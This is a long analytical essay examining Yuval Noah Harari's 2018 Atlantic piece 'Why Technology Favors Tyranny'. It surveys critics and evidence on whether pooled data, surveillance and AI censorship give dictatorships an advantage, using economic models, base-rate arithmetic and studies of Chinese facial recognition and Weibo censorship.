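# Yuval Noah Harari's "Why Technology Favors Tyranny": argument, evidence and influence

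## What the essay argues and how its first readers responded

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari published the essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* in the October 2018 issue of the American magazine The Atlantic, as part of a series on whether democracy is dying. Harari argues that artificial intelligence could remove the practical advantages that helped democracies outperform dictatorships in the late twentieth century, and that it will concentrate power in a small elite unless people act to prevent this.

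Harari is a historian and philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He became widely known through *Sapiens*, a history of humankind with admirers in the technology industry. According to The Atlantic (2024), Bill Gates wrote a blurb for it and Mark Zuckerberg promoted it. Harari adapted the essay from a later book, *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. He wrote the issue's piece on AI, while other contributors covered more familiar political subjects, such as polarization in Poland (Anne Applebaum) and the decline of lodges, unions and neighborhood associations in America (Yoni Appelbaum).

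Harari mostly uses "AI" to mean machine learning, which is building software by fitting a statistical model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Much of his argument depends on this meaning, because such software tends to improve with more data.

### The argument, part by part

Harari begins by describing how ordinary people's fears have changed. In 1938 the common man could see himself in the heroic steelworker on a propaganda poster, but in 2018 he hears about blockchain and machine learning and suspects that none of it concerns him. The people who made the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions were vital to the economy but lacked political power. In Harari's reading, many supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump still had political power but feared that they were losing their economic worth. He thinks future revolts may therefore target an elite that no longer needs the people it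 rules, and that irrelevance is much harder to fight than exploitation. He weakens his use of Brexit and Trump as early evidence by conceding that technology's role in the present crisis of liberalism is debatable and that most people in Birmingham or Mumbai are barely aware of AI.

The second part explains what would make people irrelevant. Liberalism, Harari writes, reconciled workers with owners and natives with immigrants by promising everyone a larger slice of a growing pie. Earlier machines competed with people mainly in manual skills, so displaced workers could move to jobs that needed thought. AI competes in cognitive skills too, and nobody knows of a third kind of skill in which humans will always keep an edge. Harari expects new jobs to appear for some decades, many of them in teams of people and computers, but most will demand expertise that an unemployed labourer lacks. Even these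 jobs might eventually disappear, as he illustrates with chess.

He adds that software has two abilities that no individual worker can match, connectivity and updatability. Two self-driving cars approaching a junction can act as parts of a single algorithm, and a laboratory with a new medicine could inform every AI doctor in the world at once. He argues that it might therefore make sense to replace all the humans in a line of work even if some of them still do it better. Harari expects repeated disruptions, with people retraining many times, and by 2050 perhaps a "useless class", his term for people whose labour the economy no longer needs and who cannot retrain fast enough to regain a role. The causes he lists include a shortage of jobs, a lack of relevant education and a lack of mental stamina.

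Harari argues that people who lose their economic value might also lose their political power, while the same technology makes them easier to watch and steer. He worries that AI will "probably always obey its human masters", whoever they are, not that it will rebel as in science fiction. He describes surveillance in the West Bank and imagines a harsher version in North Korea, then argues that rulers may seldom need such methods. Bots could manipulate voters using data about their individual fears and hatreds, and elections could continue as a facade. He calls a regime that uses mass data collection and AI to monitor, predict and steer its population a "digital dictatorship".

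The third part also contains the claim that Harari calls the biggest and most frightening, that machine learning might give dictatorships an advantage over democracies. He treats the two systems as ways of handling information. Democracy distributes data processing and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorship concentrates both in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody at the center could process everything fast enough to decide well, and Harari gives this as one reason the Soviet economy lagged behind the American one. His argument resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. Machine learning might now favor dictatorships because it works better with more data, and a state that ignores privacy could pool the records of a billion people.

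In the last part of the essay, authority passes to "networked machines" without anyone seizing it. People already trust Google to find information and to guide them through a city, and Harari expects them to start asking algorithms what to study, where to work and whom to marry. Elections and free markets rest on the idea that individuals make their own choices, and they "might cease to make sense" once individuals stop doing so. This account is a little at odds with the previous part, where AI is an obedient tool in the hands of an elite. The two are compatible if somebody owns the machines and can tilt the advice, but Harari mostly leaves readers to make that connection.

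### Premises and conclusion

Put in order, and without the examples, the argument runs as follows.

1. Democracies usually outperformed dictatorships in the late twentieth century because they processed information better. (Historical claim)
2. They did so because the technology of the time could not handle large amounts of information in one place. (Historical claim)
3. Machine learning makes central processing practicable, and it works better the more data it has. (Claim about present technology)
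4. Centralized systems may therefore become more efficient than distributed ones. (Forecast)
5. In the twentieth century the masses sought to turn their vital role in the economy into political power. (Historical claim)
6. AI competes in cognitive as well as manual skills, so many people may lose that role. (Forecast, from a claim about the present)
7. AI makes monitoring and manipulation cheap, and it will probably obey whoever controls it. (Forecast, with present examples)
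8. People will hand more and more of their decisions to algorithms. (Forecast)

Conclusion: unless societies act, power will concentrate in a small elite, and liberal democracy might become obsolete.

These premises support at least two separate arguments, so refuting one does not refute the whole essay. The argument about efficiency (premises 1 to 4) concerns competition between states. The argument about lost economic value and cheap control (premises 5 to 7) concerns what happens inside a state, and it could be sound even if dictatorships keep making worse decisions than democracies. Premise 8 describes a loss of control that does not require a dictator.

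The efficiency argument also does not explain why a democracy that processes information less well than its rivals, and so presumably grows more slowly, would turn into a tyranny. Harari's remarks about the growing pie suggest an answer, since a bargain that depends on larger slices for everyone would fail once growth stopped. But he does not make that connection, and he says the pie may well keep growing.

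Harari uses "may" and "might" more than forty times in the body of the essay. About a fifth of these uses have other purposes (the common man's condition in 1938 "may have been grim"), and the rest mostly soften predictions. He says that a useless class might arise and that a loss of political power might follow. He is less cautious about history, stating flatly that democracies won because they were better at processing information. Only afterwards, when discussing the Soviet Union, does he narrow this to one reason among several. He also makes a few forecasts firmly. He calls it "undoubtable" that the new technologies will bring humankind its hardest trials yet, and he thinks AI will "almost certainly" help the powerful to consolidate their power.

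The title states a general fact about technology, but the essay mostly describes what AI might do. The contents list of The Atlantic (2018) on the digital newsstand Magzter calls it "How AI Could Give Rise To Tyranny", which is closer to what Harari wrote. His hedges are honest, but they make the forecasts hard to prove wrong, so a test of the essay has to focus mainly on its historical claims and the mechanisms it proposes.

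### The remedies

Harari makes three proposals. The first is to spend as much money and time on exploring and developing human consciousness as on improving AI. Otherwise, he fears, clever computers will only serve human greed and hatred.

The second, which he calls more practical and more immediate, is to regulate the ownership of data. Harari predicts that politics, once a struggle over land and later over factories, will in this century be a struggle over the flow of data. Law has little experience with an asset that anyone can copy endlessly and move at the speed of light, and he leaves open whether the data about his own DNA belong to him, a government, a corporation or humanity. He grants that nationalization would curb the big companies but doubts that people are better off in the hands of "overmighty governments". He could hardly recommend it given premise 4, since a state that owned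 everyone's data would be well on the way to the system he fears.

Harari's third remedy is to keep distributed data processing more efficient than centralized processing, but he does not say how. This advice is difficult to combine with his second remedy. If pooled data really do produce much better algorithms, a democracy that breaks up its pools for safety will have worse algorithms. The two remedies work together only if somebody finds a way to get comparable results from scattered data. The political scientist Henry Farrell therefore had some reason to mock the proposed steps as urgent but "Curiously Non-Specific" in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023).

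### The first responses

The essay was online by 5 September 2018, when the computer scientist Philip Wadler recommended it in a blog post, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). Wadler called the article thoughtful and wrote that anyone working in computing should be considering the issues in it. He then quoted the passage on chess without further comment. Democracy Digest's notice, also titled *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, highlighted the claim about efficiency and the closing advice, again without criticism. Its excerpt includes Harari's statement that democracies used to be far better at processing information, but omits his explanation that this was due to the limits of twentieth-century technology.

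The prospect of human irrelevance struck Deric Bownds, who writes a blog about the mind. In Bownds (2018), *Is Democracy Dying?*, he found Harari's article the most compelling in the issue and compared it with the closing pages of Harari's earlier book *Homo Deus*, where Harari predicts that algorithms without consciousness may soon know people better than they know themselves. The comparison shows that the last part of the essay restates a thesis Harari already held rather than reacting to the politics of 2018.

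The magazine's readers seem to have responded more to other articles. The letters in The Atlantic's *The Conversation* (2018) respond to Jeffrey Rosen on James Madison and Appelbaum on civic habits, and none mentions Harari. The same page quotes praise from Barack Obama, but for the series as a whole.

Fuller objections appeared on Mind Matters, the news site of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which defends what it calls human exceptionalism. In *AI is indeed a threat to democracy* (September 2018), the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor agreed that there was a danger but disputed its cause. He argued that totalitarianism tends to grow out of democracies: Bolshevism followed the Kerensky government, Nazism the Weimar Republic, and Mao's rule the republic of Sun Yat-sen. A czar or a kaiser, in his view, would have hanged the leaders of such movements. If he is right,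 technology endangers liberty by making democracy more immediate, since any would-be tyrant can now reach a crowd without gathering it in one place.

Egnor's historical evidence is weak. Weimar is a valid example, but Kerensky's provisional government had not been put in office by a national election, and decades of war and one-party rule separate Sun Yat-sen from Mao. Egnor also counts only the democracies that fell. The objection doesn't address Harari's claim about efficiency either, since that claim is about how well democracies and dictatorships perform, not how they begin. Harari even allows that tyranny could exist in a country where elections still function.

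Egnor's second point is better. He takes up the self-driving cars and notes that two men in a crowd avoid each other by looking, two drivers by signalling, and two passengers in automated cars by doing nothing. Safety improves at each step, but people understand less of what is keeping them safe. Likewise, nobody outside a search engine company, and perhaps nobody inside it, can say which political views its ranking favors. Egnor calls this obscurity the gravest danger of AI to liberty, and the speed at which ideas spread online makes it worse. Harari raises a related issue when he writes that the top results of a Google search already define "truth", but his concern is that people lose the ability to search and decide for themselves. He says little about whether they could inspect the algorithm they rely on.

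Mind Matters followed with a three-part podcast in which the philosopher Jay Richards and the center's director, Robert J. Marks, discussed the essay. The last part appeared on 1 November 2018, and a combined version ran in May 2019. The notes to Mind Matters' *Does Technology Favor Tyranny?* call the forecast silly and summarize it as the view that AI "will ultimately destroy democracy". That summary is closer to the essay's title than to its text, in which Harari wrote that liberal democracy "might become obsolete". The podcast's second part warns that forecasting is hard, but Harari had already largely taken that into account.

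Richards also made a positive argument, which Mind Matters' *Philosopher* (2019) quotes. He holds that people are distinguished by their capacity to develop virtue, and above all by "creative freedom", the ability to train and constrain oneself so as to do something meaningful that was impossible before. Because that freedom is a source of new information, he argues, an information economy should keep a place for the human person at its center. Harari's essay partly answers this. He also expects new creative jobs, but he worries that most displaced workers will not qualify for them. Richards shows at most that human beings have something machines lack, which leaves open Harari's question of whether employers will pay billions of people for it.

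In the third part, according to the notes to Mind Matters' *The End of Human Drama* (2018), the two speakers faulted Harari for underestimating people's ability to govern what they create. This criticism doesn't apply to his pages on surveillance, where he assumes that people govern AI completely and asks which people. It is stronger against the last part of his essay. He gives no reason why people who take an algorithm's advice on films and routes must eventually let it choose their spouses, except that he expects experience to teach them to trust it.

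The economist Arnold Kling responded more briefly in an undated post, *A totalitarian future?*. He observed that computers had so far made highly intelligent people more productive, and that Harari extrapolates this trend until everyone else loses autonomy. He contrasted this with the writer George Gilder's book *Life After Google*, which takes the opposite view. Gilder would move security away from central providers using private cryptographic keys, which, as Econlib explains, individuals hold instead of governments or Google. Harari's essay already mentions one such technology, blockchain, as a possible counterweight, but judges it to be still at an early stage and recalls that enthusiasts once expected the internet to free people from central control as well.

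Kling's readers took the dispute further. One compared AI with nuclear weapons, which many people had expected to spread to every small group but which stayed with a few states because they were difficult and expensive to build. He thought the collection and analysis of vast amounts of data would stay concentrated for the same reason. Another replied that the device in his own hand would always hold more information about him than any central machine.

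By the end of 2019 the idea had spread well beyond comments on the essay. Farrell's *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*, posted on the blog Crooked Timber on 25 November, opens with what he called the "collective wisdom" emerging in Washington that machine learning was turning China into an all-efficient technocratic state, finally able to gather good information and respond to its citizens. He offered a contrary conjecture. Four years later, Farrell said Harari's essay had been "warping debate since 2018". He added that he regularly assigns it to students because it is wrong in a useful way and collects several common misperceptions in one place. He considers the main one to be that more data and better algorithms can solve a dictatorship's trouble in finding out what is true.

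## Does pooling data make dictatorships more efficient?

Harari gives two examples of the advantage he fears most. He writes that someone who disregards privacy and puts all the information about a billion people into one database will get much better algorithms than someone who respects privacy and has partial information on a million. He also writes that a government that made DNA sequencing compulsory and pooled everyone's medical records would gain "an immense advantage" in genetics and medicine over societies that keep such data private. The dictator's wish to gather everything in one place would then become a strength, though it was a handicap in the twentieth century.

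Both examples concern the quality of algorithms, which is different from the quality of government, since a state could lead the world in genetics and still build too few houses.

The economists Brynjolfsson and Benzell argued in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, dated 30 July 2018, that digital technology lets organizations centralize information that used to be scattered, which makes it easier to centralize decisions as well. They thought centralizing information could be valuable but named inequality and corruption among the possible results.

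### Knowledge that never reaches the center

Harari blames the Soviet Union's bad decisions partly on a shortage of processing power. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) describes a different problem, which a faster computer would not obviously solve. The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek granted that economists had fully worked out the mathematics of the best allocation, but objected that no planner ever has the data the equations require. One person knows which ships would otherwise sail half empty, and another knows of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. Much of this knowledge is out of date before anyone could report it.

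Hayek's solution was the price system. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and everybody who uses it economizes without needing to know why. One of Farrell's readers recalled an old joke about planners' need for market prices, in which the Soviets spread communism across the world but keep Finland capitalist so that they know what goods cost.

In a 2023 Project Syndicate column, the economist Daron Acemoglu asked whether AI overturns Hayek's argument. Some people hope for an "AI socialism" in which planners with good enough models outperform the market. Acemoglu replied that Hayek was mainly concerned with how people adapt to change, and so with how they create information as well as use it. Much of what people know "cannot enter into statistics", in Hayek's words, and Acemoglu concluded that even an all-powerful language model could not handle that knowledge.

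He also pointed out that a ruler may have the right information and deliberately misuse it. Stalin had enough information to allocate grain properly in the early 1930s, but he used it to extract as much grain as possible, and five million Ukrainians died in the resulting famine. Harari compares dictatorships with democracies on innovation and economic growth, and giving such a ruler more information improves neither. Better data would have made Stalin more efficient only in the sense of helping him get what he wanted.

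Acemoglu's later work gives another reason to doubt that a central system can rely indefinitely on the knowledge it collects. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes a paper he wrote with Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. When people study a problem of their own, they usually also add to the general knowledge that everyone shares. AI agents that do this work for them give them less reason to learn, so shared knowledge may shrink, and in the extreme case useful general knowledge gradually disappears. This result is theoretical and applies to free societies too, but it matters more to a planner who has closed down the other places where people find things out.

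### The best case for centralization

Far more knowledge can enter into statistics now than when Hayek wrote in 1945. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the case for centralization more carefully than Harari does. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, they accept Hayek's reasoning but argue that its premises are ceasing to hold because of AI.

Their model describes a firm with a headquarters and local managers, for instance a chain of cafes. Everyone decides how much effort to put into tasks that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Later they divide the proceeds according to how much each person adds to the various groups that could have formed. Someone who owns the shop and its ovens could earn something even if negotiations failed, so they have more reason to make the effort.

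Suppose first that only the manager can hold the local knowledge. Then she should own the shop. Headquarters could do nothing useful with the ovens without her, and taking them away would only make her try less hard. This is Hayek's conclusion, reached by way of incentives. Now suppose that AI turns her knowledge into records that can travel. Headquarters can own the shop and the knowledge together, and the benefits of coordinating many shops come into play. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let s be the share of that value she could realize alone. With two managers, central ownership is certain to produce more if

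λ > 1 + 3s.

If she could realize a third of the value alone, central ownership is better whenever coordination more than doubles the value of her effort. If she could realize none of it alone, any gain from coordination is enough. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better below the threshold.

Headquarters must still be able to process what it receives. If there are n shops and headquarters can handle k of them, the condition for similar managers becomes

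λ > (n/k) × (1 + s(n + 1)/(n − 1)).

In a chain of 100 shops with s = 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort about twelvefold for the condition to hold if headquarters can handle ten shops, but only by about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI raises k, because models can now process hundreds of pages or more at once, search very large collections for relevant facts and answer faster.

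Harari's essay contains only the argument about k. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add an explanation of how the shopkeeper's knowledge reaches the capital.

Their evidence comes from American business. In the 1980s, headquarters at the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and central managers then decided what each one would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. These facts are consistent with the model, but retail chains had other reasons to grow, and most of this history predates modern machine learning.

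Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss reasons decisions might stay local. Models do worse on rare cases with little data. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act by itself. Laws may require human judgment or forbid large pools of data. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, but they accept that local decisions may be better in periods of turbulence.

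The economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that knowledge will move only toward the center. His paper *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* notes that in a franchise, much of the unwritten skill, for example in marketing and supply chains, is at headquarters, while the local routines are already in a manual. AI could therefore give a restaurant owner the forecasting tools of a big company and make the company unnecessary. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge can flow outward, but think coordination will usually still favor the center. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms.

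That leap is the main problem with using the model to defend Harari. A chain that misjudges its customers loses sales to competitors within weeks. Its sales figures are hard to fake for long because they can be checked against the money received. A government that plans a whole economy has removed much of this correction, and nothing in the model replaces it. Walmart is good evidence that a large organization can run on central data when it buys and sells in a market it does not control.

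### What a thousand times more data buys

Harari is right that machine learning generally works better with more data, but it matters how much better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research in which the performance of models follows a power law, so that each further improvement takes a multiple of the previous data and not a fixed extra amount. A simple formula of this kind is

error = a·N^(−α) + b.

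Here N is the number of records, a sets the size of the error that more data can remove, and α determines how quickly that error falls. The last term, b, is the error that remains however many records one adds, because the records are systematically wrong.

Going from a million people to a billion multiplies N by 1,000. The first term then falls to half its value if α is 0.1, or to about an eighth if α is 0.3, while b stays the same. The following numbers are invented for illustration and assume that the removable error is 8 percentage points with a million records.

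| Database | Total error if α = 0.1 | Total error if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million records, b = 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 billion records, b = 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion records, b = 7 | 11 | 8 |

If the records are equally honest, the database of a billion people gives much better results than the smaller one. If its records are more distorted, it still does better when additional data improve results quickly, but not when they improve them slowly. So Harari's comparison holds only if pooling does not distort the records too much, a condition he does not discuss. He also assumes that the bigger database has fuller records on each person, which would improve its results further, provided the additional details are true.

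Farrell's 2019 post on Crooked Timber gives a political reason to expect b to be large in a dictatorship. It argues that machine learning is less universally effective than its mythology suggests, and that it can magnify biases already in the data. Decisions based on biased data then produce more biased data. If police go where past arrests were high, they will make more arrests there, and the new figures will seem to confirm the old ones. People in a democracy can at least protest, sue or publish an exposé. Farrell conjectures that where they cannot, the weaknesses of authoritarian rule and of machine learning would reinforce each other.

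Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) developed the conjecture in "Spirals of Delusion," an article in *Foreign Affairs*. They treat governments as systems that act and then need to find out whether the action worked. In a democracy, elections, opposition parties and a free press supply that information, if imperfectly. An autocrat who silences critics also silences people who would report mistakes, and officials whose careers depend on a number have a strong incentive to make it look better. Chinese local officials could win promotion through rapid growth, and they often manipulated the statistics. During Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved people from their homes into city apartments to meet the targets, but those people fell back into poverty.

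Their strongest example is the outbreak of COVID-19 in Wuhan. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China had built an internet-based system for reporting diseases to the central government, but the local authorities chose not to use it. They punished the doctor who raised the alarm and kept reporting no new cases until important political meetings were over.

These examples show that officials in closed regimes falsify data, but not that machine learning makes matters worse. People did the falsifying in each case, and a ruler might use AI to bypass them. Satellites can photograph lights at night, and meters can record electricity use, without relying on a provincial governor's reports. Farrell later described the arguments of the Foreign Affairs article as "plausibility claims", though he thinks Eddie Yang's test on censored Chinese posts supports them. *The Skynet That Failed* (2019), which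 quotes and extends his post from the same year, takes a more moderate position. It compares AI with the mathematical programming and systems analysis of the years after the Second World War, which measurably improved what states could do but had significant limits and could be hazardous when misapplied.

Even accurate data may not help if nobody can act on them. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* presents a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other, and subordinates who know better have no chance of stopping the leader. Someone in such a regime already has the necessary information, and a larger database would not give frightened ministers more influence over the leader.

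The formula also treats N and b as independent, but in politics they are not. People who know that the state will use a record to reward or punish them start to manage what goes into it. A patient who expects the police to read his medical file will not tell his doctor about his drug use. Building the billion-person database may therefore raise b as well as N, and this effect is likely to be stronger under harsher regimes.

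Fear will not distort all kinds of data equally. People cannot alter their genomes out of fear, so Harari's DNA example is about as favorable to pooling as any he could have chosen. But pooling DNA data does not really require a dictatorship. A democracy with a national health service holds medical records on most of its population and can let researchers use them under rules that patients accept.

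### Where state data helps

The best evidence for Harari's premise comes from facial recognition, where the data are also hard to fake. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether Chinese facial recognition companies develop more commercial products after they gain access to government surveillance data. For example, a company may sign a contract with a city's police, train its software on video from street cameras and then use that software to make a product for shops.

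The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese companies in the industry and searched almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for ones involving these companies. They called a police or other public security contract data-rich if the local government had bought more surveillance cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce otherwise. They then tested whether a company's software registrations increased more after its first contract if that contract was data-rich. Because both groups had won contracts from security agencies, the comparison mostly controls for the money, reputation and connections that come with any such contract.

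Over three years, a data-rich contract led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce one, an increase of 20.2% on the level before the contract. It also led to about 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9%. Companies with data-rich contracts were already older and better funded, but the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts. The result held when the researchers excluded contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and when they looked only at companies whose first contract came from outside their home province.

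This is much stronger evidence than anything in Harari's essay, and it runs against the view that authoritarian data are mostly garbage. But the researchers counted registered products, not profits or accuracy, and their software sorted products by type of customer correctly only about 72% of the time. They compared companies within China, so they could not tell whether China as a whole gained on other countries. Beraja and colleagues explicitly leave open whether surveillance states have an advantage in AI innovation. They also warn that giving data to selected companies could discourage new ones from entering the market.

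The data in the study came from the cameras of individual prefectures rather than from one central pool, and private companies competed for the contracts and sold the resulting products to private customers. The state helped by collecting a great deal of information and sharing some of it, which is closer to industrial policy than to central planning. Better facial recognition may also help a government find a person in a crowd, but it will not help with economic planning decisions such as how much steel to produce.

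### Data against computing power

In 2018 many people thought data would decide who led in AI. The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee called data the new oil and China the new OPEC. Farrell and colleagues use his comparison to introduce the view they oppose. China has over a billion people and weak protections against state surveillance, so if data were decisive, it should be ahead by now.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. A shortage of computing power is a more likely explanation for the gap than a shortage of data, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

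Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research that found that models improve with computing power and size as well as with data. They report that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better training methods have made that power more effective. Harari's own essay includes an example that suggests human data are not always necessary: AlphaZero, the chess program he admires, learned without any human games.

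All this counts against the idea that whoever holds the most personal records will have the best AI. General-purpose models learn largely from text and computer code, and a secret police archive adds little to their ability to write software or prove theorems. Data still matter, as the power laws that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite show, and they also matter in specialized fields such as facial recognition. But they are one input among several, and a state cannot make up for a lack of chips by collecting more personal data.

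The ranking of models is much weaker evidence about which kind of regime governs better. China and the United States differ in many ways besides their form of government, including their access to advanced chips, and comparing only two countries cannot separate the effects of these differences. If computing power is the scarce resource, AI may still concentrate power, but in the hands of those who can pay for data centers, currently mostly American companies. A lag of some months would also hardly prevent Chinese ministries from using very capable models to analyze the figures that local officials send them, though the results would still depend on whether those officials had told the truth.

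## Does AI give a ruler reliable control?

A ruler who receives false economic figures may still stay in power if he can find his opponents and stop them. Harari thinks AI will make this much easier. His main example is the West Bank, where he says Israel has created a working prototype of a total-surveillance regime. When Palestinians make a phone call, post on Facebook or travel between cities, Israeli microphones, cameras, drones or spy software are likely to pick it up, and algorithms help the security forces decide who might be a threat. He thinks Israel therefore needs surprisingly few soldiers to control about 2.5 million people.

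In October 2017, Harari writes, a Palestinian labourer posted a photo of himself next to a bulldozer at work, with the Arabic for "Good morning!" Facebook's translation software misread the word as "Hurt them". Israeli forces suspected he meant to run people over and arrested him. They let him go when they discovered the error, but the post still came down.

Harari presents this incident as a primitive preview of what billions of people may experience. The software wrongly flagged an innocent man. Anyone who read Arabic could have cleared him by looking at the post, so the software did harm only because people acted on its output without checking. However, the mistake seems to have had little consequence for the security forces, and much of the later debate is about whether such errors limit a ruler's control or only make it crueller.

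For his second example, Harari imagines that North Koreans might one day have to wear a bracelet that records what they do and say, along with their blood pressure and brain activity. Someone who showed signs of anger at a picture of Kim Jong Un could be in the gulag the next day. But fear also raises blood pressure, and under that threat even loyal citizens would be afraid when they looked at the picture. The threat would make the readings unreliable unless the sensors could distinguish fear from anger, which Harari assumes they eventually might.

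### The arithmetic of rare opponents

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that errors of this kind are a permanent problem for dictators. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the police act. A lower threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, while a higher one spares more innocent people but misses more real threats (false negatives). The paper calls this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

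Their example is a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. Suppose this means that it flags 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It then finds about ten threats and flags about 10,000 innocent people, so roughly one alert in a thousand is right. In general,

share of alerts that are right = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

Here p is the base rate, the share of the population that poses a threat; s is the share of threats the system flags; and f is the share of innocent people it flags.

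Better software can lower f, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. The table uses their rate of ten threats in a million and an assumed detection rate of 99% throughout.

| False-positive rate (f) | Innocent people flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
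| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |

They are right that the trade-off never disappears, because somebody would still have to choose a threshold in the last row. But ten false alarms in a million people is a small number.

Whether any system could reach the last row depends on the task. It is plausible for matching a clear photograph to a face on file, but much less so for predicting who will organize a protest next month. Most people who resemble a future organizer, such as those who are angry about unpaid wages and in touch with others who are angry, never organize anything. If their records look the same as an organizer's, more computing power cannot distinguish them. Scanning people every day can also produce new errors every day. Ten false alarms a day add up to 3,650 a year, though some may involve the same people.

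Still, even the worst system in the table is useful to a police force. About one in 1,000 of the people it flags is a threat, a hundred times the rate of one in 100,000 in the whole population. In a country of 1.4 billion people, it would flag about 14 million. If a first check took an hour per person, a team of fewer than 8,000 full-time analysts could check them all in a year. Anastasopoulos and Lian rightly call human review a bottleneck, but a rich state can pay for many reviewers. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan, or about $198 billion, on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget.

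A ruler may also be willing to punish innocent people. The 99% system will almost certainly flag an active opponent but has only a 1% chance of flagging someone who stays quiet. Staying quiet is still far safer, so the threat can deter people even though nearly all the alerts are wrong. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that false positives build up grievances and teach people that obedience does not guarantee safety. This is a real drawback, but its size depends on what happens to the people flagged, such as whether the police question 10,000 people or imprison them.

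The rare-events problem also disappears if the state looks for something common. Suppose 300,000 people in the million secretly hate the ruler. The same system would flag 297,000 of them and only 7,000 others, so about 98% of its alerts would be right. If the North Korean bracelet could measure anger at all, its alerts might therefore be quite reliable, but Kim could hardly imprison almost a third of his subjects.

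### What surveillance has achieved so far

Anastasopoulos and Lian support their argument with China's "threshold whiplash", their term for cycles in which the state tightens control and then abruptly loosens it. During the pandemic, a color-coded Health Code determined who could travel or leave home. It sent some people into quarantine by mistake, and in 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. Public anger grew, demonstrators in several cities held up blank sheets of paper that November, and Beijing dropped most of its restrictions in December.

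This is weak evidence for the calibration dilemma. The Health Code was meant to find infected people rather than dissidents, and officials in Henan deliberately overrode it. Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge that economic strain also contributed to the policy change. The protests do show that heavy surveillance failed to prevent a large, decentralized movement, although the authorities later detained or pressured some participants.

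Anastasopoulos and Lian make a distinction that fits this difference between preventing a protest and finding the protesters. They accept that AI can confirm a suspect's identity, but think it is far less reliable at picking out "risky" people among millions of ordinary citizens. In 2019 the Moscow metro's cameras identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had demonstrated alone. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia had stopped recognizing the court. In Iran, by contrast, cameras that detected women without a hijab did not end the defiance or stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The regime survived by shooting protesters, possibly killing more than 30,000.

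The best quantitative evidence is more favorable to Harari. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined data on Chinese procurement of facial recognition with records of local unrest. Unrest led local governments to buy more of the technology, and these purchases reduced later unrest. But Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, 2026) point out that recorded incidents of dissent in China have continued to rise. Both findings can be true, because cameras can prevent some protests while unpaid wages and land seizures cause others. Carrozza and colleagues also allow that surveillance may be preventing some dissent.

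They think AI may help aspiring autocrats more than established ones. China added its digital tools to an existing network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations, but a government without such a network can now buy much of the equipment as a finished package.

### Censors that learn from censored speech

Surveillance deals with people who have already done something visible, but a ruler also wants to remove dangerous messages before they spread. The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested how well AI can do this in a repressive state. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and scored them with a Chinese social media company's political sensitivity model.

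Yang found that the more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurate the AI became. The cause is preference falsification, which means saying in public something other than what one privately thinks, along with silence. Frightened people do not write the sentences that a censor's software needs as examples. In a crisis many of them suddenly do, and the software has had few similar examples to learn from. The 2023 abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that accuracy fell further during crises. The 2025 version, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, repeats the finding and calls the mechanism the "authoritarian data problem". According to Purdue University, where Yang now works, the paper is forthcoming in the *American Journal of Political Science*.

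Adding more censored posts barely improved accuracy, because it left the systematic error in place. Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added uncensored posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users, because they wrote things that people on Weibo avoid. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) concludes that the openness of democracies can make dictatorships better at censorship.

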